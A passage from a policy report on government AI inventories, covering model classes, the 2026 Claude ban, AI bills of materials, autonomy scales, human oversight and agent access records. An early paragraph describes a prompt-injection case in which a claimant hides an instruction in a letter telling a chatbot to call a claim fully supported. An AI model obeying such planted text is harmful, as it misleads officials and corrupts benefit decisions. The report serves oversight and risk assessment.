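Apart from failing in different ways and needing different tests, classes of model differ in what else someone could make them do.

| Class | Typical failure | Suitable test | Other things it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regression with a dozen inputs** | Scores become less accurate as the population changes | Compare scores with later outcomes, group by group | None, because it only produces a score |
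| **Image classifier** | Errors rise when somebody installs a new camera or scanner | Count errors on labelled images from the same equipment | None, because it only produces labels |
| **Large language model** | Fluent text omits or invents facts | Check statements against their sources, and plant hostile instructions in the input | Write code, draft emails or operate any tool that somebody connects |

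The last column is easy to overlook. The benefits office's text classifier can only put one of its labels on a file, so the most a dishonest claimant can cause is a wrong label. The chatbot is more exposed because a claimant could hide a sentence in a letter telling the model to describe the claim as fully supported by evidence, and the model might follow it. The office could also start using the chatbot to draft refusal letters without buying or installing anything, so staff might not think to update the chatbot's inventory entry.

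Two models of the same class can behave quite differently. Scientific American makes this point about the Pentagon, where staff who had spent months with one model had to adapt to the failings of another. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said users of a military intelligence platform preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was in a legal dispute with Claude's maker at the time, so his ranking deserves some caution, but the models plausibly differed.

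Models also differ in what they refuse to do. Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*, reports that the court found Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. An office that replaced its model might therefore lose a safeguard or gain an obstacle without any change to the model class in its inventory entry.

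### How the US question changed

The US inventory has treated model class differently every year. In 2023, agencies described their techniques in their own words. The 2024 form had no question on the subject. In 2025, agencies chose from a fixed list that included classical machine learning, generative AI, natural language processing, computer vision and agentic AI.

The list improved completion. Das and colleagues found that the share of entries reporting a technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 (about 315 entries) to 99.3% in 2025 (about 3,586). Readers can now see where each kind of AI is common. Generative AI accounted for 57.8% of entries about human resources, and computer vision for 24.2% of those about law enforcement.

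But the answers are much less specific. Some of the 2023 entries named methods such as regression or convolutional neural networks, a design often used for images. "Classical machine learning", which accounts for 70.2% of science entries, could mean a regression simple enough for someone refused a benefit to work through with a calculator, or a combination of a thousand decision trees that nobody could check by hand.

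The options also overlap, because they describe different aspects of a system. "Computer vision" refers to the input, "generative AI" to the output and "agentic AI" to the way the system works. The benefits office's agent reads text, writes text and takes actions, so an official could reasonably put it under natural language processing, generative AI or agentic AI. Counting the entries marked "agentic AI" would therefore be a poor way to count federal AI agents, because it would miss any that officials had put under another heading and might include ordinary chatbots whose sellers call them agents.

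The Dutch register has the opposite problem. Peljto and colleagues note that its field on how an algorithm works has no sub-fields, so officials can be as specific as they like, but their answers are hard to count. A short list followed by one line of free text would make the answers easy to count and still leave room for detail.

### Counting generative AI without a column for it

In July 2025, GAO published the best-known figures on the growth of generative AI in the American government. Across 11 agencies, it counted 32 generative uses for 2023 and 282 for 2024, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI went from about 6% of the total to 25% and accounted for nearly half of the growth. Other uses grew by about 54%.

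GAO based the count on the use cases that agencies had submitted to OMB. The 2024 form had no question about technique, so someone had to decide from other information which uses were generative. The 2023 form had only ten fields, so a generative system would have been harder to recognise that year. Some of the ninefold increase may therefore come from fuller descriptions.

GAO also chose agencies that had publicly reported generative uses in 2023 or 2024. This made sense for a review of how agencies manage generative AI, but it means the 25% probably overstates the government-wide share. The increase is too large for these problems to fully explain.

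### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Agencies already using the technology would have six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Every agency now needed to know which of its systems depended on Anthropic's models. The agencies had published their 2025 inventories only a month earlier.

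FedScoop reviewed the disclosures of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic at least once. It called this "almost certainly an undercount". Other uses came to light in other ways:

| Agency | Use of Claude | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| **NASA** | Two staff chatbots, one in pilot and one planned | Inventory, which named Sonnet 3.5 |
| **Office of Personnel Management** | Summaries, drafting and decision support, in a test environment | Inventory |
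| **International Trade Administration** | Analytical reports and charts | Inventory |
| **Idaho National Laboratory** | Help with coding, in pilot | Inventory |
| **Customs and Border Protection** | Document summaries and text generation | Inventory, which named Anthropic as one of several vendors |
| **Veterans Affairs** | Reviewing cybersecurity incidents | Inventory, under Andesite AI |
| **Treasury** | Coding by about 100 engineers | A spokesman |
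| **State** | Part of StateChat, a chatbot with thousands of users | An anonymous source |
| **Defense** | Part of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting platform | Reuters' anonymous sources |

The inventories mostly revealed experiments. At least four of the systems they revealed were still plans, pilots or tests, while the three uses discovered in other ways were all in everyday service. This is a problem for risk assessors, because missing a targeting platform is much worse than missing a pilot chatbot.

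The agencies may not have broken any rules. The Defense Department doesn't have to file an inventory, and code generation is one of the common tasks that agencies are allowed to report in a separate file. Treasury's engineers may have started using Claude after the department compiled its list. In each case, an outsider can't tell from the inventory which model is in use.

Even NASA's entries, the most specific of the group, leave some doubt about the exact model. Anthropic released two versions of Sonnet 3.5, in June and October 2024, and the name alone doesn't show which one a chatbot was using.

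### Models inside other companies' products

Some uses were hard to find because the agency reached the model through another company's product. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies Maven. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March that Maven relied on several prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. StateChat also runs on Palantir's software. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well. An inventory entry might therefore list one of those suppliers without mentioning Claude, as FedScoop notes, and a search for "Anthropic" would miss it.

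Agencies had to find out which of their own systems relied on Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025 and could switch off that direct access at once. For everything else, it told its divisions' chief information officers to focus on "understanding dependencies". Contractors had the same problem, and National Law Review's *The Government’s Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) advised them to check both their direct use of Claude and the software and cloud services they buy.

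When a judge asked in July how agencies were using Anthropic's products, the government's lawyer answered in general terms that some were experimenting through test environments, pilots and third-party vendors, according to FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says*. The government may have had a fuller list, but the public still had no better account five months after the order.

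The Pentagon also took longer than planned to remove Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the department had aimed to finish by the end of August but was still using Claude after that because it was part of several systems. According to Scientific American, staff had to remove each connection separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could connect to a classified system.

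Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it. A base-model field in its inventory would have shown that dependence before the dispute began. The Pentagon would have had to keep that inventory internal, because publishing the names of the models in its classified systems would help an adversary.

### Where the order stands

Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government-wide ban in March, and GSA, which runs much of the government's purchasing, restored Anthropic to its previous status. In August, Lin ruled that the ban and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Alder (2026) notes in *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* that Anthropic lost a few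 claims, including one about the separation of powers.

The Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that designation. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

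The Pentagon's ban is in force, but civilian agencies are free to use Claude and use it heavily. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA signed a new agreement in October that gives these agencies a 40% discount. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that federal civilian use grew about 20-fold in a year. Usage can grow without any new systems, but the inventories published in January are almost certainly a poor guide to where Claude is running now.

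The episode also shows a drawback of better records. If every entry had named its base model, agencies could have complied faster with an order that a court later found unlawful. A government can use that information to punish a supplier as well as to find systems with a dangerous flaw. Agencies would still need it if a flaw appeared, and they would have less time to find the affected systems than the six months Trump gave them.

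### Vendor names in the high-impact entries

The American form has a field for the vendor's name, but agencies often leave it blank. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, an independent table compiled from the 2025 inventory, shows an answer for 115 of the 445 high-impact entries, about 26%. Government Executive also counted 445 high-impact entries. A blank isn't always an omission, because an agency that built its own system may have no vendor to name.

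At least 11 of the 115 answers are placeholders, so at most 104 entries, or 23%, name a supplier. The FBI lists three licence-plate readers, numbered 1 to 3, and gives the vendor of each as "AI Service Provider". Four facial-recognition entries from ICE have "Law Enforcement Sensitive" in the same field.

Some answers name the wrong part of the system. For one tool that verifies travellers' identities, Customs and Border Protection lists the makers of the phones and webcams. An assessor would want to know about the part that decides whether two faces match, but the field doesn't identify it.

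The table is still useful for finding shared technology. At least nine entries mention NEC, a Japanese company that makes face-matching software, but they identify it in five different ways, one of which is a two-sentence explanation that ICE gets the technology through Customs and Border Protection. If a researcher found that NEC's software made more mistakes with some groups of travellers, a patient reader could identify nine places to look, while a computer matching exact names would find only five.

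The vendor's name usually doesn't identify which language model a system uses. The Social Security Administration lists "Microsoft / OpenAI" as the vendor for a tool that helps with vocational assessments in disability cases. That suggests a GPT model, but OpenAI has released many GPT models.

### Products built on Chinese models

Private companies can also sell products without naming the base model. This has become a political issue because many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*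 (2026).

Customers may not know which model a product is built on. In March 2026, Cursor's maker released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming the model underneath it. A user soon found a reference to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the product's technical identifiers. The company then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 and done a lot of further training, and a co-founder said it had been a mistake to leave this out of the announcement.

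A buyer who doesn't know which base model a product uses can't look up the weaknesses other people have found in that model, some of which may have survived the product's extra training. The base model's origin doesn't establish that the product is unsafe. An American company can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers without sending any data to China, and extra training can change a model's behaviour substantially.

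The House chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would face the same difficulty as the Anthropic order, because the government's inventory has no field for the base model. Officials would have to rely on sellers to disclose it, and those with the most to lose would have a reason not to.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the components in an AI system, including its models and sometimes the data behind them. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the pieces of code in an ordinary program so that customers can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

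Two formats are common. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0. They cover the type of model, how it was trained, its known limitations, whether it used sensitive personal information, and whether the system can act without human involvement. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has treated machine-learning models as a type of component since version 1.5. It can include a model card, and its "pedigree" section can record which earlier model the current one was derived from, so Cursor's maker could have listed Kimi there.

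Suppose the benefits office's chatbot uses a language model that runs on the supplier's computers and a small search model that runs on the office's own. A simplified record, with invented names, might look like this:

| Field | Main model | Search model |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | ClaimsWriter | FileFinder |
| **Version** | 2026-03-01 | 1.4 |
| **Supplier** | Example Software | Example Software |
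| **Built from** | OpenBase 70B | None |
| **Task** | Summarise case files | Find relevant pages |
| **Known limits** | May omit documents from long files | Poor with handwriting |
| **File fingerprint** | None available to the office | A 64-character code |

The record would supply most of the details about the chatbot's model that an inventory entry omits. If researchers reported a fault in OpenBase, the office could find out in seconds that it might be affected. An agency with hundreds of products could search all their records at once, as Health and Human Services needed to do in February. The agency could also see how much its products depend on the same few model families, as most agents on the market do.

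The last row shows the main weakness. A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The office can calculate the code for the search model and confirm that it has the version on the list. It never receives the file for the main model, so it has to trust the supplier about the name and version. Statistical tests of a model's answers can sometimes reveal a substitution, but they are harder to carry out than comparing two codes.

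Hosted products can also change without the customer installing anything, so the record needs updating when they do. Some hosted products, including StateChat, use several models. Even a complete list of those models would not show which one wrote a particular answer, unless the system also kept a log.

A 2021 executive order on cybersecurity encouraged federal suppliers to produce software bills of materials, but none of the American, British, Dutch, Canadian or EU AI inventory forms has a field for an AI bill of materials. An agency can still ask for one in a contract. If the supplier has good reason to object to publication, the agency could keep the full document private and copy the base model and version into its public inventory entry.

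## How much the system does without a person

An assessor who knows which model a system runs on still needs to know whether anybody checks what it does. The US federal inventory covered this for one year, with a multiple-choice question on OMB's 2024 form about whether the AI could decide or act "without direct human involvement" in a way that might significantly affect people's rights or safety. Respondents who chose "other" had room to explain.

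Agencies had to answer the question only for uses they had classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 351 such uses among its 2,133 entries. Das and colleagues found that more than 60% answered "no". Officials could also choose "other" or leave the question blank, so the rest were not necessarily all "yes".

OMB dropped the question in 2025. The nearest thing to a replacement on its new form is a question about whether a high-impact system has a fail-safe. An agency could truthfully answer "yes" both for a system that needs approval at every step and for one that runs all night with an off switch.

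### What a yes or no leaves out

The 2024 question combined two conditions, so an official could answer "no" either because a person approves every action or because the actions the AI takes alone are minor. The phrase "direct human involvement" is also vague, since it covers both a clerk who reads the whole file before deciding and one who clicks "approve" all day. If one clerk had to approve all 1,000 of the benefits office's daily files in eight hours, they would have just under 29 seconds per file.

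A "yes" also leaves out a lot. The office's agent might be able only to increase payments by itself, or it might be able to cut them too. Staff might review its changes the next morning, or learn of a mistake only when a claimant complains. Because the question was about what the AI *can* do, an official might answer "yes" for a feature the office had switched off.

The question was still worth asking, because if the 60% figure covers all 351 uses, at most about 140 had an answer other than "no", few enough for an assessor to look at each one.

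### Why the model doesn't settle it

Suppose the benefits office uses one language model in three ways. In the first, the model suggests reducing a payment and a clerk makes the change. In the second, the model prepares the change and a clerk approves it. In the third, the model makes the change and lists it in a report the next morning. The model is identical each time, but a mistake wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time in the first case and could leave a claimant unable to pay the rent in the third.

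Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before every action.

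### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts recent AI scales by whether they measure the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

Feng and colleagues use the user's role. They illustrate their levels with one imagined research agent, keeping its model, tools and instructions the same throughout. At level 2, the agent tells the user when it can't open an article, and the user decides what to do. At level 5, it finds a way round any obstacle by itself. The same scale applied to the benefits office would look like this:

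| Level | User's role | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Operator | The clerk plans and runs the case, and the agent helps on request |
| **L2** | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part |
| **L3** | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the clerk for advice and preferences |
| **L4** | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or needs a consequential action approved |
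| **L5** | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. This separates systems that a single scale would group together. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get a 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only a 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game, while Claude gets a 3.

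The same system can rank differently on the two scales. Suppose the benefits office lets its agent work through the files alone but requires a clerk's approval before the agent reduces any payment. On Feng's scale this is L4, because the clerk only approves. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it best fits level 3, "intermediate autonomy", where the system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions.

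Converting between the scales adds to the confusion. Staufer and colleagues required at least intermediate autonomy for their index of agents, and they treat that level as equivalent to Feng's L2. But at L2 the clerk would share the planning and could take over the work, which isn't how this agent operates. The same agent could therefore appear in three records as a 2, a 3 and a 4. An inventory that records a level should name the scale and include a sentence on what the person does.

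Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude with tools a single autonomy rating, though they acknowledge that a different deployment can change a system's profile. Feng and colleagues instead hold that a system has no autonomy level to rate until someone has decided how the user and the agent will work together.

### Reading an agent's code

Reading the software that runs an agent is one way to check its declared level. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always" (consult a person after every step), "terminate" (carry on until told to stop) or "never". Three researchers scored each application on this setting and on four other attributes, such as what actions it could take and whether it kept logs.

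Seven of the ten applications were set never to consult a person. The researchers determined this by reading the code, which is cheap and safe because nobody has to run the agent. They agreed with each other reasonably well, scoring 0.64 overall on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about the same for human input (0.65) but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to spot in the code.

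The human-input scores also have problems. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that consults a person and others that work without consulting anyone. Yet Dream Team is among the seven applications scored as "never" consulting a person, and GraphRAG is among the two scored as "always" doing so. Cihon and colleagues also point out that the setting doesn't show what a person is approving. An agent that needs approval for every mouse click could have the same value as one that needs it only after trying several tools.

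Ten applications are too few to describe agents in general, but the study found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings. An agency could record such a setting in a minute if its supplier told it where to look.

Feng and colleagues object that code can't show how people and agents interact in practice. They propose testing an agent without help first, then adding more human involvement in each round until it passes. This would measure how much help an agent needs rather than how much it gets in use. For example, an office might run a poor agent unattended. That agent would fail the first round and could receive a lower autonomy level than the one it operates at.

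### What people let agents do

The largest study of autonomy in use comes from Anthropic, which could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. It also studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message, and Anthropic couldn't connect the sampled calls into sessions.

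Most stretches of independent work in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Users may have come to trust the tool more or given it bigger jobs.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for programmers, who can test code before releasing it. This kind of oversight would be harder for a benefits clerk, who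 may have to read the whole file to spot a wrong summary.

Of the tool calls from other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex work (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

These figures are rougher than they look because Claude did the classifying. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there, so Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. The estimates can also miss human review, because a customer's staff might check the results later, where Anthropic can't see. The 73% is therefore best read as an upper bound on the involvement visible at the moment of the action, not on all human review.

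The sample also consists of actions rather than deployments, so an agent that edits files thousands of times affects the results far more than one that changes a single payment. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The study can't show how autonomous a typical government agent is, but it shows that a developer can measure autonomy at scale.

### The declared level and the level in use

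When Anthropic did this research, Claude Code required approval for each action by default. An official who described the tool that way in an inventory would have described the product accurately, but more than 40% of sessions by its most experienced users did not run that way.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that automated checks would by default replace most manual approval on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The correct entry for an office now depends on which plan it bought, when it last checked and which settings its staff have changed.

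The AI Agent Index has a similar limitation. Staufer and colleagues recorded autonomy levels and approval rules for all 30 agents, but where a product lets customers build their own agents, they assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. This is a sensible way to describe a product, but a particular office may run something much more restricted.

An inventory could record both the level of autonomy the office has approved and a figure from the logs, such as the share of actions a person approved last month. A large mismatch between them would be a good reason to investigate.

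### Is there really a human in the loop?

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part before a system's output has its effect, and officials often use the phrase as if it fully described that person's role. Das and colleagues give the example of Nediser, a radiology tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department compared it to a trainee who drafts reports for a senior radiologist to review. In 2025 the department replaced this comparison with the statement that Nediser "always requires human in the loop". The older wording was much better because it identified who checks the work and what they check.

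In 2022, the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can therefore make faulty tools look acceptable.

People who review a computer's recommendations don't simply follow them. In a study published in 2023, Friso Selten and two colleagues tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers tended to trust and follow its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to trust. Such officers would catch some errors, but they would be most likely to miss those that confirmed what they already suspected, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to correct human bias.

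Reviewing also becomes tedious, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic suggests that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic also reports that its automated checks did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, but it has an interest in that result because its customers get more done when the agent doesn't have to wait.

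Even careful reviewers might approve 97% of the requests, because most are probably harmless. Suppose a benefits clerk approves 970 of 1,000 payment changes, and ten of the 1,000 are wrong. The 30 rejections might include all ten errors or none of them, and the approval rate would be the same. To measure how well the clerk catches errors, the office could add some known mistakes to the queue and count how many the clerk rejects.

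Das and colleagues recommend that agencies replace general assurances about review with statements of when it happens, what evidence the reviewer sees, whether they can reject the output, how much training and time they have, and how an affected person can challenge the result. Most of these questions have short factual answers. An office that couldn't supply them would have little basis for claiming that its reviewers can catch mistakes.

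### Scores that decide which cases people see

Even when a person makes every decision, the system can have a large effect on the results because it determines which cases get attention. Das and colleagues describe three models at the Social Security Administration that do this. One picks out disability claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so staff can decide them quickly. The other two flag claims with a "high likelihood of error" for closer review.

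Suppose the benefits office's classifier ranks 1,000 files by the chance of an overpayment, and staff have time to investigate the top 50. If two claimants were overpaid the same amount by mistake, the one ranked 40th has to repay it, while the one ranked 60th never hears about it. If the model systematically ranks one group of claimants too high, staff will find more overpayments in that group even if they treat every file they open fairly. The office might then train the next version on those results and strengthen the bias.

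The 2024 question would probably not have revealed this, since an official could truthfully answer that the AI takes no action without a person. The autonomy scales would not reveal it either, because a tool that only sorts files would rank low on both. Agencies classed almost half of the sorting tools in the 2025 inventory as high-impact, so they do recognise the problem in many cases.

Reviewing some cases regardless of their score gives an agency a basis for comparison. The British benefits ministry, for example, can compare what staff find in its control group with what they find in the cases its model rated high-risk. An inventory entry could record whether a system ranks cases, what share of them a person then examines, and whether anyone checks a random sample of the rest.

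### Crash reports that include the level

Road safety has a public record that does include the level of automation. Carmakers use a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it. At Level 2, a car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 it does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no driver in those conditions, and at Level 5 it never needs one.

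In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which a system at Level 2 or above was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. It published the reports in two groups, one for Level 2 and one for Levels 3 to 5.

The reports helped the regulator notice patterns. In October 2024 it began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a Level 2 system despite its name, after four reports of crashes in conditions such as sun glare and fog, one of which killed a pedestrian. Without a record that the same kind of system was running each time, the crashes could have looked like unrelated accidents in bad visibility.

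The categories can mislead. Level 2 describes what the driver is supposed to do, so a car still counts as Level 2 if its driver falls asleep. The other group includes both a private car that drives itself in traffic jams and a robotaxi with nobody inside. The 30-second rule is useful because a crash still counts if the system switches off just before impact, but it also means a report doesn't establish that the system was at fault.

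The biggest gap is mileage. The order didn't require companies to report how far people had driven with each system on, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. In the first data release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 Level 2 crashes, or about 70%. This doesn't show that its system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had a very large number of these cars on the road and they sent crash data back automatically, whereas another manufacturer might never have heard about a similar crash. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has published its own mileage, and researchers have used it to compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers.

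The benefits office would need an equivalent figure for its agent. Ten wrong payments in a night would be an error rate of 20% if the agent had changed 50 payments, and 0.2% if it had changed 5,000.

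## What the system can reach and change

Actuation access is what a system can change outside itself, through tools, credentials, network connections or machinery. It can vary independently of autonomy, so the benefits office could set up the same language model in four ways:

| | **Can only read files and display text** | **Can change payments** |
|---|---|---|
| **A clerk approves every step** | It summarises a file when a clerk asks. The clerk might rely on a bad summary. | It prepares each change for a clerk. A tired clerk might approve a wrong one. |
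| **Works alone overnight** | It summarises 40,000 files. If it gets 1% wrong, staff will have 400 bad summaries in the morning. | It processes 40,000 files. If it gets 1% wrong, some of those 400 claimants will already have lost money. |

The office can limit the agent's access by changing one login. The limit then applies every night without further work, although the agent can no longer do whatever it needed the access for. Limiting its autonomy by requiring approval takes staff time every day, so a short-staffed office may get more protection from limiting access than from adding approvals that nobody has time to do properly.

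### A record with eight parts

An inventory could record access in eight parts. The answers below are invented, but they fit the benefits office's agent:

| Part | What to record | The benefits office's agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of action** | Whether it can read, write or execute (run programs) | Reads and writes, but can't run programs |
| **Systems and data** | Each system it can use, and the kind of data there | Case files, including medical letters; payment amounts, but not bank details |
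| **Credentials** | Whose account it uses, who can cancel the account, and when it expires | Its own account, which the IT team can cancel; no expiry date |
| **Open internet** | Any connection outside the office's network | Only to the supplier's model service |
| **Spending limits** | The largest change it can make, and how many it can make per hour | None |
| **Physical equipment** | Any machinery, vehicles or locks it can operate | None |
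| **Other agents** | Whether it can start more agents, and how many | Up to nine copies of itself when there is a backlog |
| **Undoing actions** | What staff can reverse, and for how long | Payment records, for 30 days |

An assessor could find several problems in this record within a minute. The agent has no spending limit, and its account stays open until somebody remembers to close it. The parts of the record also affect one another. If the office fixed the missing limit by allowing each agent 100 payment changes an hour, the agent and its nine copies could still make 1,000 between them. The limit would have to apply to the account that all ten share.

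Permission to run programs is usually the broadest an agent can have. An agent that can only read and write is limited to the records someone has given it access to, but one that can run programs might do anything its account allows, including things nobody thought to list.

The record should cover what an agent can read as well as what it can change, because the agent can pass on what it reads. Even this agent, which has no general internet access, sends the text of case files to the supplier whenever the model processes them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that an agent may also combine data from several sources, and that the result may be more sensitive than any of them. A clerk allowed to see two lists separately might not be allowed to see what the agent works out from both.

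The last row also needs care. The office can restore a payment record within 30 days, but doing so won't cancel the late fee a claimant owes the landlord.

### Where the information already exists

The office wouldn't have to research most of these answers, since its computers need many of the same facts in order to let the agent in. The facts are spread over several places, each with its own gaps:

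| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission system** | What each account may do | An agent working through a person's account |
| **Tool connections** | Which tools the agent can call | What each tool's own login allows |
| **Security authorisation** | That somebody reviewed a computer system and approved its use | Anything connected after the review |
| **Activity logs** | What the agent has done | What it could do but hasn't yet done |

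Tool connections can change while an agent is running. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, lets an agent discover tools as well as use them. A list of tools made at launch may therefore be incomplete a month later.

The records are also often worse than they should be. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two security specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, describes how organisations give agents access in a hurry. Some people give an agent their own passwords. If a clerk did this, the payment system would log the agent's changes under the clerk's name, and nobody could later tell which ones the clerk had made. Others run an agent on their own computer under their own account, so the agent can open everything they can, and the organisation struggles to keep a central list of its agents. Some use a long-lived key that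 works for whoever holds it and often gives much more access than the task requires.

NIST's specialists recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. An office that did this for security reasons would also have most of a record of what each agent can access. An office that hadn't would benefit from at least adding the question "Does the agent have its own account?" to its inventory form.

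The standard advice is to follow "least privilege", which means giving an account only the permissions it needs. According to a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), organisations have begun to apply this principle to agents. It is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can fully predict which permissions it will need. Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions. An office might respond by granting broader access than the agent needs, to avoid interruptions.

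Even good access records rarely appear in a public inventory. The American, British, Dutch, Canadian and EU forms have no direct question on access, and the American question on security authorisation has produced answers that are hard to interpret. The IT team that manages the permissions also probably seldom meets the policy official who fills in the form. An export from the permission system might run to hundreds of lines, so somebody has to condense it into eight short answers before it can go on the form.

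### Giving each agent an identity

An access record is more useful if people can connect it to the agent that is acting. If someone changes a record in the payment system, for example, the office needs to know whether the change was made by a clerk, the office's own agent or somebody else's agent.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his colleagues, examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. The paper presents it as a broader version of a watermark, a hidden mark showing that AI produced some text or an image. Because an identifier can cover everything an agent does, including its use of outside tools, it can help where a watermark can't, such as when an agent changes a number in a payment record. The paper also discusses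 the implications for privacy and the concentration of power, since whoever collects the identifiers and logs could learn a great deal about the people using the agents.

A second paper, Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as one chat session. It compares this to an aircraft ID, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. The researchers think IDs are most clearly justified where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people. The benefits office's agent would qualify because it can make financial transactions.

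An inventory entry should keep the same code for years, but an agent that started afresh each evening would have a new instance ID every night. If each instance ID included the deployment's inventory code, an investigator could trace a wrong payment to the run that caused it, and from there to the inventory entry.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should support identifiers that show people when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, so an agent's actions can be easier to follow than a human agent's. It also warns that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

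### Standards for agent identity

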